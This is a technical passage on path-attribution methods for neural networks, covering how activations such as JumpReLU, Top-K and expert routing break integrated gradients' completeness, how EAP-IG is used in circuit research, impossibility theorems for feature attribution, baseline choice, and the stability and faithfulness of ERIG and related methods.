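**GELU and SiLU.** GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both functions resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. Neither is affine on any interval, but both have continuous derivatives everywhere. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* covers image classifiers that use GELU, SiLU or ReLU, and also MobileNetV4, which mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention. The paper proves a bound on how much small input changes alter its attributions, but the bound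 requires a Lipschitz continuous gradient. ReLU models don't have one, so the paper applies the bound to a copy of the model smoothed with Gaussian noise. The path identity doesn't require this smoothing, because it allows the gradient to jump.

**Softmax attention.** For each pair of tokens, an attention layer multiplies a query vector by a key vector to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The layer multiplies computed quantities twice, with exponentials in between, but all of these operations are smooth. If a path changes only the value vectors and keeps the weights fixed, the layer is linear along it. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a whole internal state.

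When the weights do change, a single gradient can be badly wrong. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. Suppose the score rises by 9.2, which takes the weight from 0.01 to 0.99. The derivative at the start is 0.01 · 0.99 ≈ 0.01, so one gradient predicts a rise of 0.09, while the integral gives the actual rise of 0.98.

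**Layer normalisation** subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes both from the current input even at inference, so it divides one input-dependent value by another and is not affine. Zhang and Wang note that it is smooth as long as the variance stays away from zero. Adding the usual small constant ε to the variance makes it smooth everywhere.

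The integral can nevertheless be hard to compute. For a token with two entries, (t, −t), the first normalised entry is t/√(t² + ε). As t goes from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.00001, a common choice, 95% of the entry's rise from 0 to 1 happens in the first 1% of the line, and a midpoint sum with 50 points gives only 0.18 instead of about 1. Without ε, the entry would equal 1 for every t above 0, and the integral would be 0. A baseline of zeros just before a normalisation layer is therefore a poor choice, even though the identity holds there for any positive ε.

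**Gated layers.** A gated layer multiplies two computed values, as in SiLU(u) · v. Such products are not CPWA, but they are Lipschitz continuous on any bounded region, which is enough for path-integrated gradients. If the gate is a ReLU and the layer's inputs are affine along the path, an exact finite sum is still possible. Between the points where the gate switches, the output is quadratic and its gradient affine, so one midpoint per segment gives the exact integral. For example, let the output be ReLU(x1) · x2 and the path run straight from (−1, 0) to (1, 2). The gate opens halfway along the path, and at the midpoint of the second half, (0.5, 1.5), the gradient is (1.5, 0.5). Each input moves by 1 over that half, so the shares are 1.5 and 0.5, and their sum of 2 is the exact change in output. A second gated layer would raise the degree of the polynomial and require more points per segment.

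### JumpReLU

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder decides how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds up one vector per feature. Many recent versions use an activation function called JumpReLU. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, defines it as

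JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

where the threshold θ is positive and each feature learns its own. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) plots the function for θ = 1, a convenient value for a calculation.

As z goes from 0 to 2, the output stays at 0 until z = 1, jumps to 1, and then rises steadily to 2. Its total rise is 2. The derivative is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so its integral is

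0 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 1

The integral misses the jump, which has size θ. The function has a derivative everywhere except at z = 1, so it is "differentiable almost everywhere", but it is not continuous. Taking more samples cannot help, because the jump does not change the derivative on either side of it. The error is largest relative to the output when a feature has only just switched on. Between z = 0 and z = 1.01, the output rises by 1.01, but the integral is only 0.01.

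A ReLU shifted to the threshold, ReLU(z − 1), has the same derivative as this JumpReLU wherever both derivatives exist. Integrating the JumpReLU's derivative from z = 0 to z = 2 therefore gives 1, the change in the shifted ReLU. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why designers prefer the function that jumps. A shifted ReLU measures a feature's strength from the threshold, so raising the threshold to keep out noise also distorts the measured strength of every feature that passes. In a JumpReLU, the threshold determines only whether a feature is on. Strength is still measured from zero, so the output jumps at the threshold.

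If the path stays above the threshold, there is no error. If it crosses the threshold upwards and then downwards, the two missed jumps cancel in the total for that feature, but they may not cancel in the model's output if later layers have changed between the crossings.

### Top-K layers and expert routing

Other sparse autoencoders use a Top-K layer, which keeps the k largest units and sets the rest to zero. The layer passes each unit on separately, and later layers can give the units different weights, so the output can jump when one unit replaces another among the k largest. The mean of the k largest values is still continuous.

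For example, let k = 1 and let two units u1 and u2 have downstream weights 1 and 3. Hold u1 at 1 and raise u2 from 0 to 2. While u1 is larger, the output is 1. When u2 overtakes it at 1, the output jumps to 3, and it then rises to 6. The total change is 5, while the gradient integrates to 3. In general, if the units tie at the value u, the jump is

(weight of the unit that enters − weight of the unit that leaves) × u

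The jump vanishes only if the weights are equal or the tied value is zero. In a sparse autoencoder, the weights are decoder vectors, which normally differ between features, so the reconstruction usually jumps when one feature replaces another.

The boundary of a JumpReLU feature depends only on the feature's own value, but a Top-K feature can drop out because a different feature grew. Noise can also change how many JumpReLU features are active. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise just before the selection. In JumpReLU autoencoders meant to have 256 active features, the number fell to 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, because the noise pushed values below their thresholds. A Top-K layer always keeps k features, so noise can only change which ones it selects.

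Mixture-of-experts models have a similar selection step. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores run, and the layer sums their outputs using weights computed from the scores. Two experts that tie for the last selected spot would receive the same weight, but they compute different functions, so the layer's output can jump when the router switches between them. If the weight is 0.3 and the switch changes the expert output from 2 to −1, the layer's output changes by 0.3 · (−1 − 2) = −0.9. Between switches, the model is as smooth as its other layers. The router in each of these layers chooses separately for every token, so a single path can cross many jumps.

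### Accounting for the jumps

If there are finitely many jumps, adding them restores the identity:

F(end) − F(start) = ∫ ∇F(x(t)) · x′(t) dt + Σ (F just after a jump − F just before it)

A program can find the jumps with the halving procedure used for activation patterns, comparing which units or experts are selected. Running the model on both sides of a jump then gives its size. The jumps sum to the completeness gap that remains once the integral has converged, so a program that needs only the total doesn't have to find each jump.

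Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the jumps among the inputs. One natural rule replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function continuous, and then narrows the ramp. Let z = 3x1 − x2 be the input to the JumpReLU, with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along the path z rises by 2, with x1 contributing 3 and x2 contributing −1. Only the second half of the path contributes to the ordinary integral, which gives (3/2, −1/2). The ramp divides the jump of 1 in the same proportion, adding another (3/2, −1/2), for a total of (3, −1). In practice, it is better to measure the jump and split it in that proportion than to sample a narrow ramp, because the samples are likely to miss the ramp.

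Training methods for sparse autoencoders already use a similar device. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) defines pseudo-derivatives that are nonzero in a small window around the threshold, so that training can adjust the threshold. But these replace the derivative with respect to the threshold, and don't restore the missing jump in an attribution to z.

Another method separates the effect of the selection from the effect of the values. In the Top-K example, if the values change first while the initial selection (u1) is kept, the output stays the same, and changing the selection then adds 5. If the selection changes first, the output falls by 1, and changing the values then adds 6. The total is 5 either way, but the split depends on the order, so an analyst who uses this method should report the order.

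Researchers can also avoid the jump by defining the path over the outputs of the JumpReLU or Top-K layer, treating these feature strengths as the inputs to explain. The network after that layer may then be continuous. But a straight path from 0 to 2 passes through strengths such as 0.5, which a JumpReLU with threshold 1 never produces.

### Only the layers after the change matter

Starting after the jump works because the identity involves only the part of the model between the quantity that changes and the output. Earlier layers determine only where the path starts and ends, so they don't need to be smooth or continuous.

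A ReLU probe on a transformer's hidden states is therefore CPWA, although the transformer is not. Fujikawa and Sato propose a detector that multiplies each token's hidden state by a matrix, applies ReLUs, takes the largest value of each feature across the tokens, and forms a weighted sum. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on short questions, it reads the hidden states at layer 14 of 32. The attention, normalisation and gating in the layers below come before the detector's input, so the exact finite sum applies to a path through hidden states. It does not apply to a path that changes the word embeddings, because that path passes through those layers.

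Fujikawa and Sato point out that if the hidden states stay fixed and the probe's weights change, the score is piecewise polynomial rather than piecewise affine, because the probe's output weights multiply values that depend on its hidden weights.

### Path integrals in circuit research

Circuit researchers look for the small part of a language model that performs a given task. They treat attention heads and feed-forward layers as nodes in a graph and the connections between them as edges. The graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by attribution patching, taking the gradient at the node that receives the edge.

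These scores can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that on one task they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. For the outliers, the output levelled off along the path to the other prompt.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the word embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions, computes the gradients for each blend, and multiplies the average gradient by the difference in the node's output. Averaging also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after an intervention. A single gradient at the original prompt doesn't work for this measure, because the divergence is at its minimum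 of zero when nothing has changed, which makes its gradient there zero for every edge. The gradient is usually nonzero at the blended prompts.

EAP-IG is not a path integral over the node's activation, even with infinitely many blends. As the embeddings move in a straight line, the activation follows a curve at varying speed, and the formula multiplies an average gradient by an overall displacement. In the small network, the inputs' line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) takes (a1, a2) from (0, 0) to (2, 3). Three calculations divide the change of 2 in the output between these two units:

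| Calculation | a1 | a2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient along the inputs' line, times displacement (as in EAP-IG) | −2/3 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Gradient times rate of change, integrated along the inputs' line (conductance) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient integrated along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the last two satisfy completeness. They disagree because c is on for two thirds of the line between the inputs but off along the whole line between the activations. Published descriptions of EAP-IG differ on which path it uses. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as interpolating embeddings, while *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) writes it as a straight path over the edge's activation. Hanna and colleagues mention a method that interpolates activations and performs about as well as theirs but takes longer on deeper models.

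Circuit researchers aim to find the edges that matter, so completeness may not be what they need most. Hanna and colleagues tested how well EAP and EAP-IG find these edges by keeping only the selected ones, replacing all other activations with those from the altered prompt, and measuring how much of the original performance survived. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well as EAP's. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. For naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG's advantage was at least 0.2 at every circuit size, on a scale where 1 is full performance. But in a task about who receives an object, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by the difference between two answers, while circuits based on real interventions exceeded 0.8.

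EAP-IG improved on EAP mainly by better identifying the top 50 or so edges, not by making consistently smaller errors. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, higher than EAP's, but its ranking of all edges was worse.

The identity gives a stronger result for a single component. If we move only that component's activation in a straight line and recompute everything that depends on it, the integral exactly equals the effect of the intervention. In the small network at (2, 1), setting a1 to 0 while a2 stays at 3 raises the output from 2 to 3. Along the path, the output falls by 0.5 until c switches on, then rises by 1.5, which gives the correct total of 1.

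Zhang and Wang used this kind of path for each attention head separately. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column is for Zhang and Wang's second-order correction.

| Model and task | One gradient | IG, 10 steps | Second-order, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 3.30 | 2.97 |
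| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 3.16 | 2.94 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 32.98 | 23.33 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 17.26 | 18.03 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 63.91 | 64.41 |

The first two rows match what the theory predicts for a smooth model. The last two are puzzling, because the integral's error should approach zero as steps are added. For Pythia-410M on names, however, Zhang and Wang report an error of 18.77% for IG with about 40 gradients per head, no better than with 10. An error that doesn't shrink probably has another source, such as a mismatch between the change made by the intervention and the one assumed in the formula. They attribute the difficulty to unusually large changes in activation, which would explain why a single second-order step fails but not why a finely sampled integral does.

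Separate paths also take a lot of compute. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang estimate 25 GPU-days per task for IG with 10 steps, whereas EAP-IG scores all edges at once with five sets of gradients. A single gradient at the midpoint is a compromise that needs less compute. *Whose Effect Is It?* compares it with the usual gradient at the starting point on sets of mirrored prompt pairs. To leading order, the usual estimate's error on these sets is twice as large as the midpoint estimate's and has the opposite sign. This is the classical relation between the trapezoidal and midpoint sums. One would expect it if each pair appears in both directions, because the two starting points are then the two ends of the same path.

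Other methods change the gradient instead of averaging it. *RelP* (2025) replaces the derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards through a network, and reports circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients (IG) with less computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares RelP with IG-based methods on Llama 3.1. It also notes that its one-step version of EAP-IG takes the gradient at the altered prompt, while EAP takes it at the original one, so the two can differ even though each uses a single gradient.

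This comparison and the one in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) both use the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), though *Matryoshka attribution* retunes Integrated Gradients instead of reusing published scores. Across four tasks and five models, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best on the benchmark's circuit track. On its other track, which tests how well a method locates a specific variable inside a model, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. At least for locating variables, an analyst who uses neurons to avoid the jumps of JumpReLU and Top-K may therefore lose little.

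## What a path attribution does and does not tell about a model

Even an exact attribution can mislead a reader about how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the small network, IG gives x2 a share of −2/3 in the output's rise from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input (2, 1). The gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 1), so lowering x2 a little would lower the output, despite x2's negative share.

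### Three questions about one input

The share, the gradient and the effect of removing an input are different quantities:

| Question at (2, 1) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output rise with a small increase in this input? | 1 | 1 |
| What is this input's share of the rise along the straight line from (0, 0)? | 8/3 | −2/3 |
| How much does the output fall if this input alone returns to 0? | 2 | −1 |

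Resetting x2 to 0 raises the output from 2 to 3, so the last entry is negative. All six numbers are correct. They differ because unit c is off around (2, 1), on for two thirds of the line from the baseline to that point, and on at (2, 0), where it outputs 2.

Completeness doesn't determine which row to use. The middle row adds up to the total change of 2, while the last row adds up to 1, and multiplying the first row by the displacement gives 3. The sums of 1 and 3 are not evidence of a mistake, because neither a rate nor the effect of a reset is meant to divide up a total. The first row is the one needed to nudge the score upwards, and the last row shows what happens when an entry is missing, provided that the model treats a missing entry as 0.

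Nor can we work out one row from another. Suppose we subtract

2·max(−x2, x2 − 1)

from the network's output. The maximum is 0 at x2 = 0 and at x2 = 1, so the outputs at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 0) stay the same. The IG shares stay the same too, because the new term depends only on x2 and has no net change along the line. But its slope at x2 = 1 is −2, so a small increase in x2 now lowers the output at rate 1 instead of raising it.

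We can also change the effect of resetting x2 without changing the shares or the gradient at (2, 1). Subtracting 2·ReLU(x1 − 2x2 − 1) leaves the network unchanged along the line and in a band around it, because this ReLU is off there. At (2, 0), the ReLU outputs 1, so the subtraction reduces the network's output from 3 to 1, and resetting x2 now lowers the output.

### The impossibility theorems

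*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind by treating the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. An analyst uses the attribution to decide between two claims about the model, for example that a small increase in x2 raises the output or that it lowers it. The detection rate is how often the analyst reports a rise when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is how often the analyst reports a rise when there is none. The two rates are equal for an analyst who ignores the model and tosses a coin.

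By the theorem, no attribution method that is complete and linear lets an analyst do better than this in the worst case. IG is complete and linear, as is SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value. The only other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, which neural networks easily satisfy.

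Piecewise-linear functions are enough for this, as the subtracted maximum above shows. Adding a function of x2 alone can give a model any desired slope in x2 near the input. The function has the extra slope there and bends back so that it takes the same value at the baseline and at the input. IG and the Shapley value assign this term zero attribution for every feature, so by linearity the model's attributions do not change. Two models can therefore have identical attributions and opposite behaviour near the input. Any rule that uses only the attributions gives the same result for both, so its detection rate on one equals its false-alarm rate on the other. ReLU networks can compute every such term exactly, since they compute all CPWA functions.

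Bilodeau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other tasks, including finding spurious features, which a model should not rely on, and algorithmic recourse, which means working out what a person could change to get a different decision.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and it can succeed where IG fails. In a ReLU network, it gives the exact effect of any change that does not cross a kink. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on the inputs that matter for it. In the small network, one run at (2, 1.1) gives 2.1 and one at (2, 0) gives 3, which answers the first and last questions in the table for x2. But each run tests only one change, so a model with thousands of inputs needs thousands of runs to reset them one at a time, and far more to reset them in combination.

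### What IG is still good for

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, and nobody chose a given trained network to defeat IG. But the attribution alone doesn't show whether the network is a harmless case. An analyst who has the weights can check whether one affine formula holds on a convex set that contains the baseline, the input and every reset point. If it does, all three rows of the table agree once we multiply the rates by the displacements. The more the gradient changes between those points, the less we can infer about one row from another.

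IG has also helped with tasks where researchers can check the result by intervention. On several language-model tasks, researchers found better circuits with averaged gradients than with single ones. Lundstrom and colleagues used conductance, the version of the path formula for internal units, to rank units of the image classifier ResNet-152, and set them to zero in order. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed the classifier's accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first generally preserved it better than removing units in random order. In a dense layer near the output, the order made little difference.

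They also attributed one part of an image to internal units. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked the units by their contribution to the IG attributions around the right-hand light and removed the top 1%. The classifier's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1% ranked by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions over the picture. The result is striking, but it comes from a single photograph, and they used IG maps both to choose the units and to judge the outcome. The accuracy experiment is better evidence because accuracy does not depend on IG.

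### The choice of baseline

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula is zero for any input that equals its baseline value, however much the model depends on that input. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets a share of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies a blackbird, where the model may well rely on the black pixels.

Changing the baseline changes the output difference that the shares add up to. If the small network's baseline is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), x2 does not change along the path and the shares are (2, 0). If the baseline is (4, 2), where the output is 5, the line to the input (2, 1) stays in one linear region and the shares are (−2, −1). The share of x1 is negative here because x1 decreases along the path, which lowers the output.

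A common remedy is to average over several baselines, such as a black image and a white one. Averaging the shares from (0, 0) and (4, 2) gives (1/3, −5/6). These add up to −1/2, which is the output, 2, minus the average output at the two baselines, 2.5. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness takes this form for any distribution of baselines. With averaging, black pixels can receive nonzero shares, but the result combines a comparison in which both inputs rise with one in which both fall, and a reader can't separate the two from (1/3, −5/6) alone.

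All-black and all-white images are unlike anything in the training data, but alternative baselines, such as training images or blurred copies of the input, are not neutral either. Each baseline represents a different definition of an absent input, and the person who asks for the explanation has to choose that definition.

### Paths through unfamiliar inputs

A path between two realistic inputs can pass through unrealistic ones. The midpoint of a straight path between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim copy of the photograph. Training does little to make the model behave sensibly at such points, yet the gradients there count as much as any others in the integral.

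Suppose that every realistic input of the small network has x2 ≥ 1/2, and add the term

k·ReLU(min(x1, 1 − 2x2))

to its output. This is 0 whenever x2 ≥ 1/2, and also at the baseline (0, 0), so the old and new networks give the same output on every realistic input. Along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the term first changes by k/2 as x1 rises and then returns to 0 as x2 rises. The shares become

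(8/3 + k/2, −2/3 − k/2)

With k = −4/3, the attributions are (2, 0), so x2 appears to play no part. No test on realistic inputs could distinguish the two networks. A developer could exploit this to hide a model's reliance on some input, and ordinary training may produce similar but smaller differences by accident.

Something like this may explain a result in *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attribution methods for networks that classify electrocardiograms. It compares networks trained on the same data for the same task with different random seeds. All of them classified well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for normal heart rhythm, where one would expect few parts of the signal to matter. The paper judges this disagreement by implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function. Two networks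 that perform equally well on a test set can compute different functions, both near the data and away from it, so their maps may differ and both be correct. But because maps vary this much between networks, a single network's map is weak evidence about the heart.

An attribution can describe the model correctly and still mislead readers about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists IG among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity to predict. For example, let x1 be a signal plus some noise, and let x2 be the noise alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. At (5, 2), with a baseline of zeros, IG gives shares of 5 and −2, although x2 alone does not help predict the signal. The share of −2 is correct for the model, which uses x2 to cancel the noise, but it does not show that x2 and the signal are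 related. The paper nevertheless counts such attributions as a failure of the methods.

### When a small change in the input changes the explanation

Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter its gradient explanation while the prediction stays the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, published the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues attributed this to the curvature of the surface on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so where the surface curves sharply, an attacker can move the input along it and change the gradient's direction without changing the output.

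In a ReLU network these surfaces are made of flat facets and change direction only at the edges between them. The small network outputs 1 at both (1.32, 0.66) and (1.3, 0.7), but its gradient is (1, −2) at the first point and (1, 1) at the second. An attacker who searches by gradient descent has trouble finding the edge, because the network's gradient is constant on each facet and carries no information about where the edge is. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus functions during the search makes the gradient vary smoothly, which gives the search a slope to follow.

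Averaging along a path helps. At the same two points, the IG shares from (0, 0) are about (1.99, −0.99) and (1.95, −0.95), so they hardly move. Lundstrom and colleagues give a condition under which such stability is guaranteed. If the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and the partial derivative with respect to input i never exceeds M in size, then the share of input i is Lipschitz continuous in the input with a constant of at most

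M + Dᵢ·L/2

where Dᵢ is the width of the range that input i can take. The first term comes from the change in displacement. For the second, moving the input by η moves the point at position t by tη, which changes the derivative there by at most Ltη, and the average of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2.

ReLU networks do not have Lipschitz continuous gradients, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that integrated gradients (IG) may then fail to be Lipschitz continuous too. One example is the maximum of x1 and x2, with a baseline of (0, 0). For the input (1.01, 1), x1 is larger all along the line from the baseline, so the attributions are (1.01, 0). For (1, 1.01), x2 is larger and they are (0, 1.01). The two inputs are about 0.014 apart and have the same output, 1.01, yet each attribution changes by 1.01. The change stays close to 1 even as both inputs approach (1, 1).

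This happens because the baseline lies on the kink, so every line from it to a point near the diagonal stays on one side of the kink for its whole length. If the baseline is at a distance δ from the hyperplane that contains a kink, moving the input by η shifts the position of the crossing by at most η/δ. A jump of J in the i-th partial derivative can then change input i's share by at most |dᵢ|Jη/δ, beyond the effect of the changed displacement. With a baseline of (0.1, 0), the shares at the two inputs are (0.91, 0) and about (0.82, 0.09), so they change modestly instead of reversing completely.

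A baseline of zeros lies on the boundary of every first-layer unit that has no bias, such as a2 in the small network. Moving the input from (0.34, 0.66) to (0.33, 0.67) changes the output from 0.02 to 0 and the shares from (0.68, −0.66) to (0, 0). Completeness holds at both inputs, but it constrains only the sum of the shares, which changes by 0.02.

Complete stability is not desirable either, at least for recourse. Suppose a person needs |x| to be at least 1 and can change x by at most 1. From x = 0.1 only an increase works, and from x = −0.1 only a decrease. If the sign of an attribution is to give the direction, it must be positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1. A continuous attribution must then be zero somewhere between them, where it gives no direction even though the person can still succeed.

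### Entropy-regularised IG

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* proposes ERIG, a method that aims for stability. Like IDGI, it weights the inputs on each small step using their partial derivatives gᵢ. IDGI's weights are proportional to gᵢ², while ERIG's are proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where τ is called the temperature. For a given weighted average of gᵢ², ERIG's weights have the highest possible entropy, meaning they are as even as possible. A low temperature concentrates the weights on the inputs with the steepest slopes, and a high one spreads them evenly.

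With τ = 3, which the paper recommends, ERIG assigns 73% of the small network's rise from 0 to 1 in the first third of the line to x1 and 27% to x2. It splits the change in the last third equally, so the total shares are (1.23, 0.77). But exp(0) is 1, so even an input that never affects the output receives a positive weight, which violates the dummy axiom. If we add a third input that the network ignores, ERIG assigns it 0.43 out of the total change of 2.

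The paper splits the effect of a small change in the input into two parts: one from the model's changed response along the path, with a bound that does not depend on τ, and one from the changed weights, with a bound proportional to 1/τ. For a ReLU network, the bounds apply only to a copy smoothed by Gaussian noise. This copy approaches the original network as the noise width σ shrinks, but the Lipschitz constant of its gradient can grow like 1/σ. The bound on the total change grows with that constant, so in the limit it gives no guarantee for the ReLU network itself.

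No such guarantee could hold there either. For the maximum of x1 and x2, ERIG with τ = 3 gives shares of about (0.59, 0.42) at (1.01, 1) and (0.42, 0.59) at (1, 1.01). The shares still jump between these two points, though by only about a sixth as much as with IG.

The paper's experiment added 50 random perturbations to each of 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest change in the attributions. On six image classifiers, this change was about 1,600 to 16,000 times smaller for ERIG than for IG. The paper reports that ERIG's attributions also changed less than IG's under adversarially chosen perturbations.

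Most of that factor disappears when the change is measured relative to the size of the attributions. By this measure, ERIG was between 4 and 84 times as stable as IG on the same classifiers. On photographs of pets, one of the five classifiers gave the opposite result, scoring 26 with ERIG and 10 with IG, where lower is better. The absolute measure favours methods that spread a total over many inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs, and if they share a change of 1 equally, the attribution vector has a Euclidean length of 1/388. Equal shares would also be almost perfectly stable, but they would be useless as an explanation. The paper acknowledges that stability alone does not make an explanation faithful, and it sets τ by experiment because the theorem can't determine the best value.

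### Testing attributions by intervention

To test faithfulness, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* changes images in the order that the attributions suggest. One test reveals the pixels with the highest attributions first and records how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. Another removes the same pixels first and records how quickly confidence falls. A separate test measures how well the highlighted pixels overlap with the object in the picture. The table gives average scores for ResNet101, a ReLU network, where SmoothGrad is a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input:

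| Method | Revealing (higher is better) | Removing (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 |

IDGI comes first in both confidence tests and last in overlap. A model may rely on a few pixels or on the background, so overlap with the object shows whether a map looks sensible to a person, not whether it describes the model. The confidence tests do involve the model, but they use only the order of the attributions, so doubling every attribution would break completeness and leave the scores unchanged. Partly deleted photographs are also unfamiliar inputs, like the points on the path.

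ERIG's lead over the best competing method in tests of this kind averaged only 0.44% across the six classifiers. Plain IG usually did worse than both ERIG and IDGI, but it did best for ResNet101 in a third test, which restores pixels to a blurred image and tracks accuracy. It scored 0.684 there, compared with 0.661 for ERIG.

A benchmark called FunnyBirds avoids some of these problems with computer-generated birds made of separate parts. An experimenter can remove a beak or a wing cleanly and measure the drop in the classifier's score. The benchmark then correlates the ranking of the parts by attribution with their ranking by this drop. Converted from the benchmark's scale of 0 to 1, the average rank correlations are:

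| Classifier | IG | IDGI | ERIG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

These values are low for a controlled setting. SmoothGrad did worst in the revealing test on photographs but does best here on two of the three classifiers, so a method's rank depends heavily on the test.

IG did much better at picking out a set of parts. On ResNet-50, keeping only the parts that IG marked as important preserved the prediction for 94% of the birds, and removing those parts changed it for 88%. The benchmark automatically sets the threshold for "important" to balance these checks against one that penalises irrelevant parts. IG's attributions also shifted to the right parts in 98% of comparisons between two alternative classes.

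Part of the gap between these results may come from redundancy. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), where either input alone can keep the output at 1, IG gives each input a share of 1/2 at (1, 1). Those shares would fail a test that deletes one input at a time but pass one that deletes both together.
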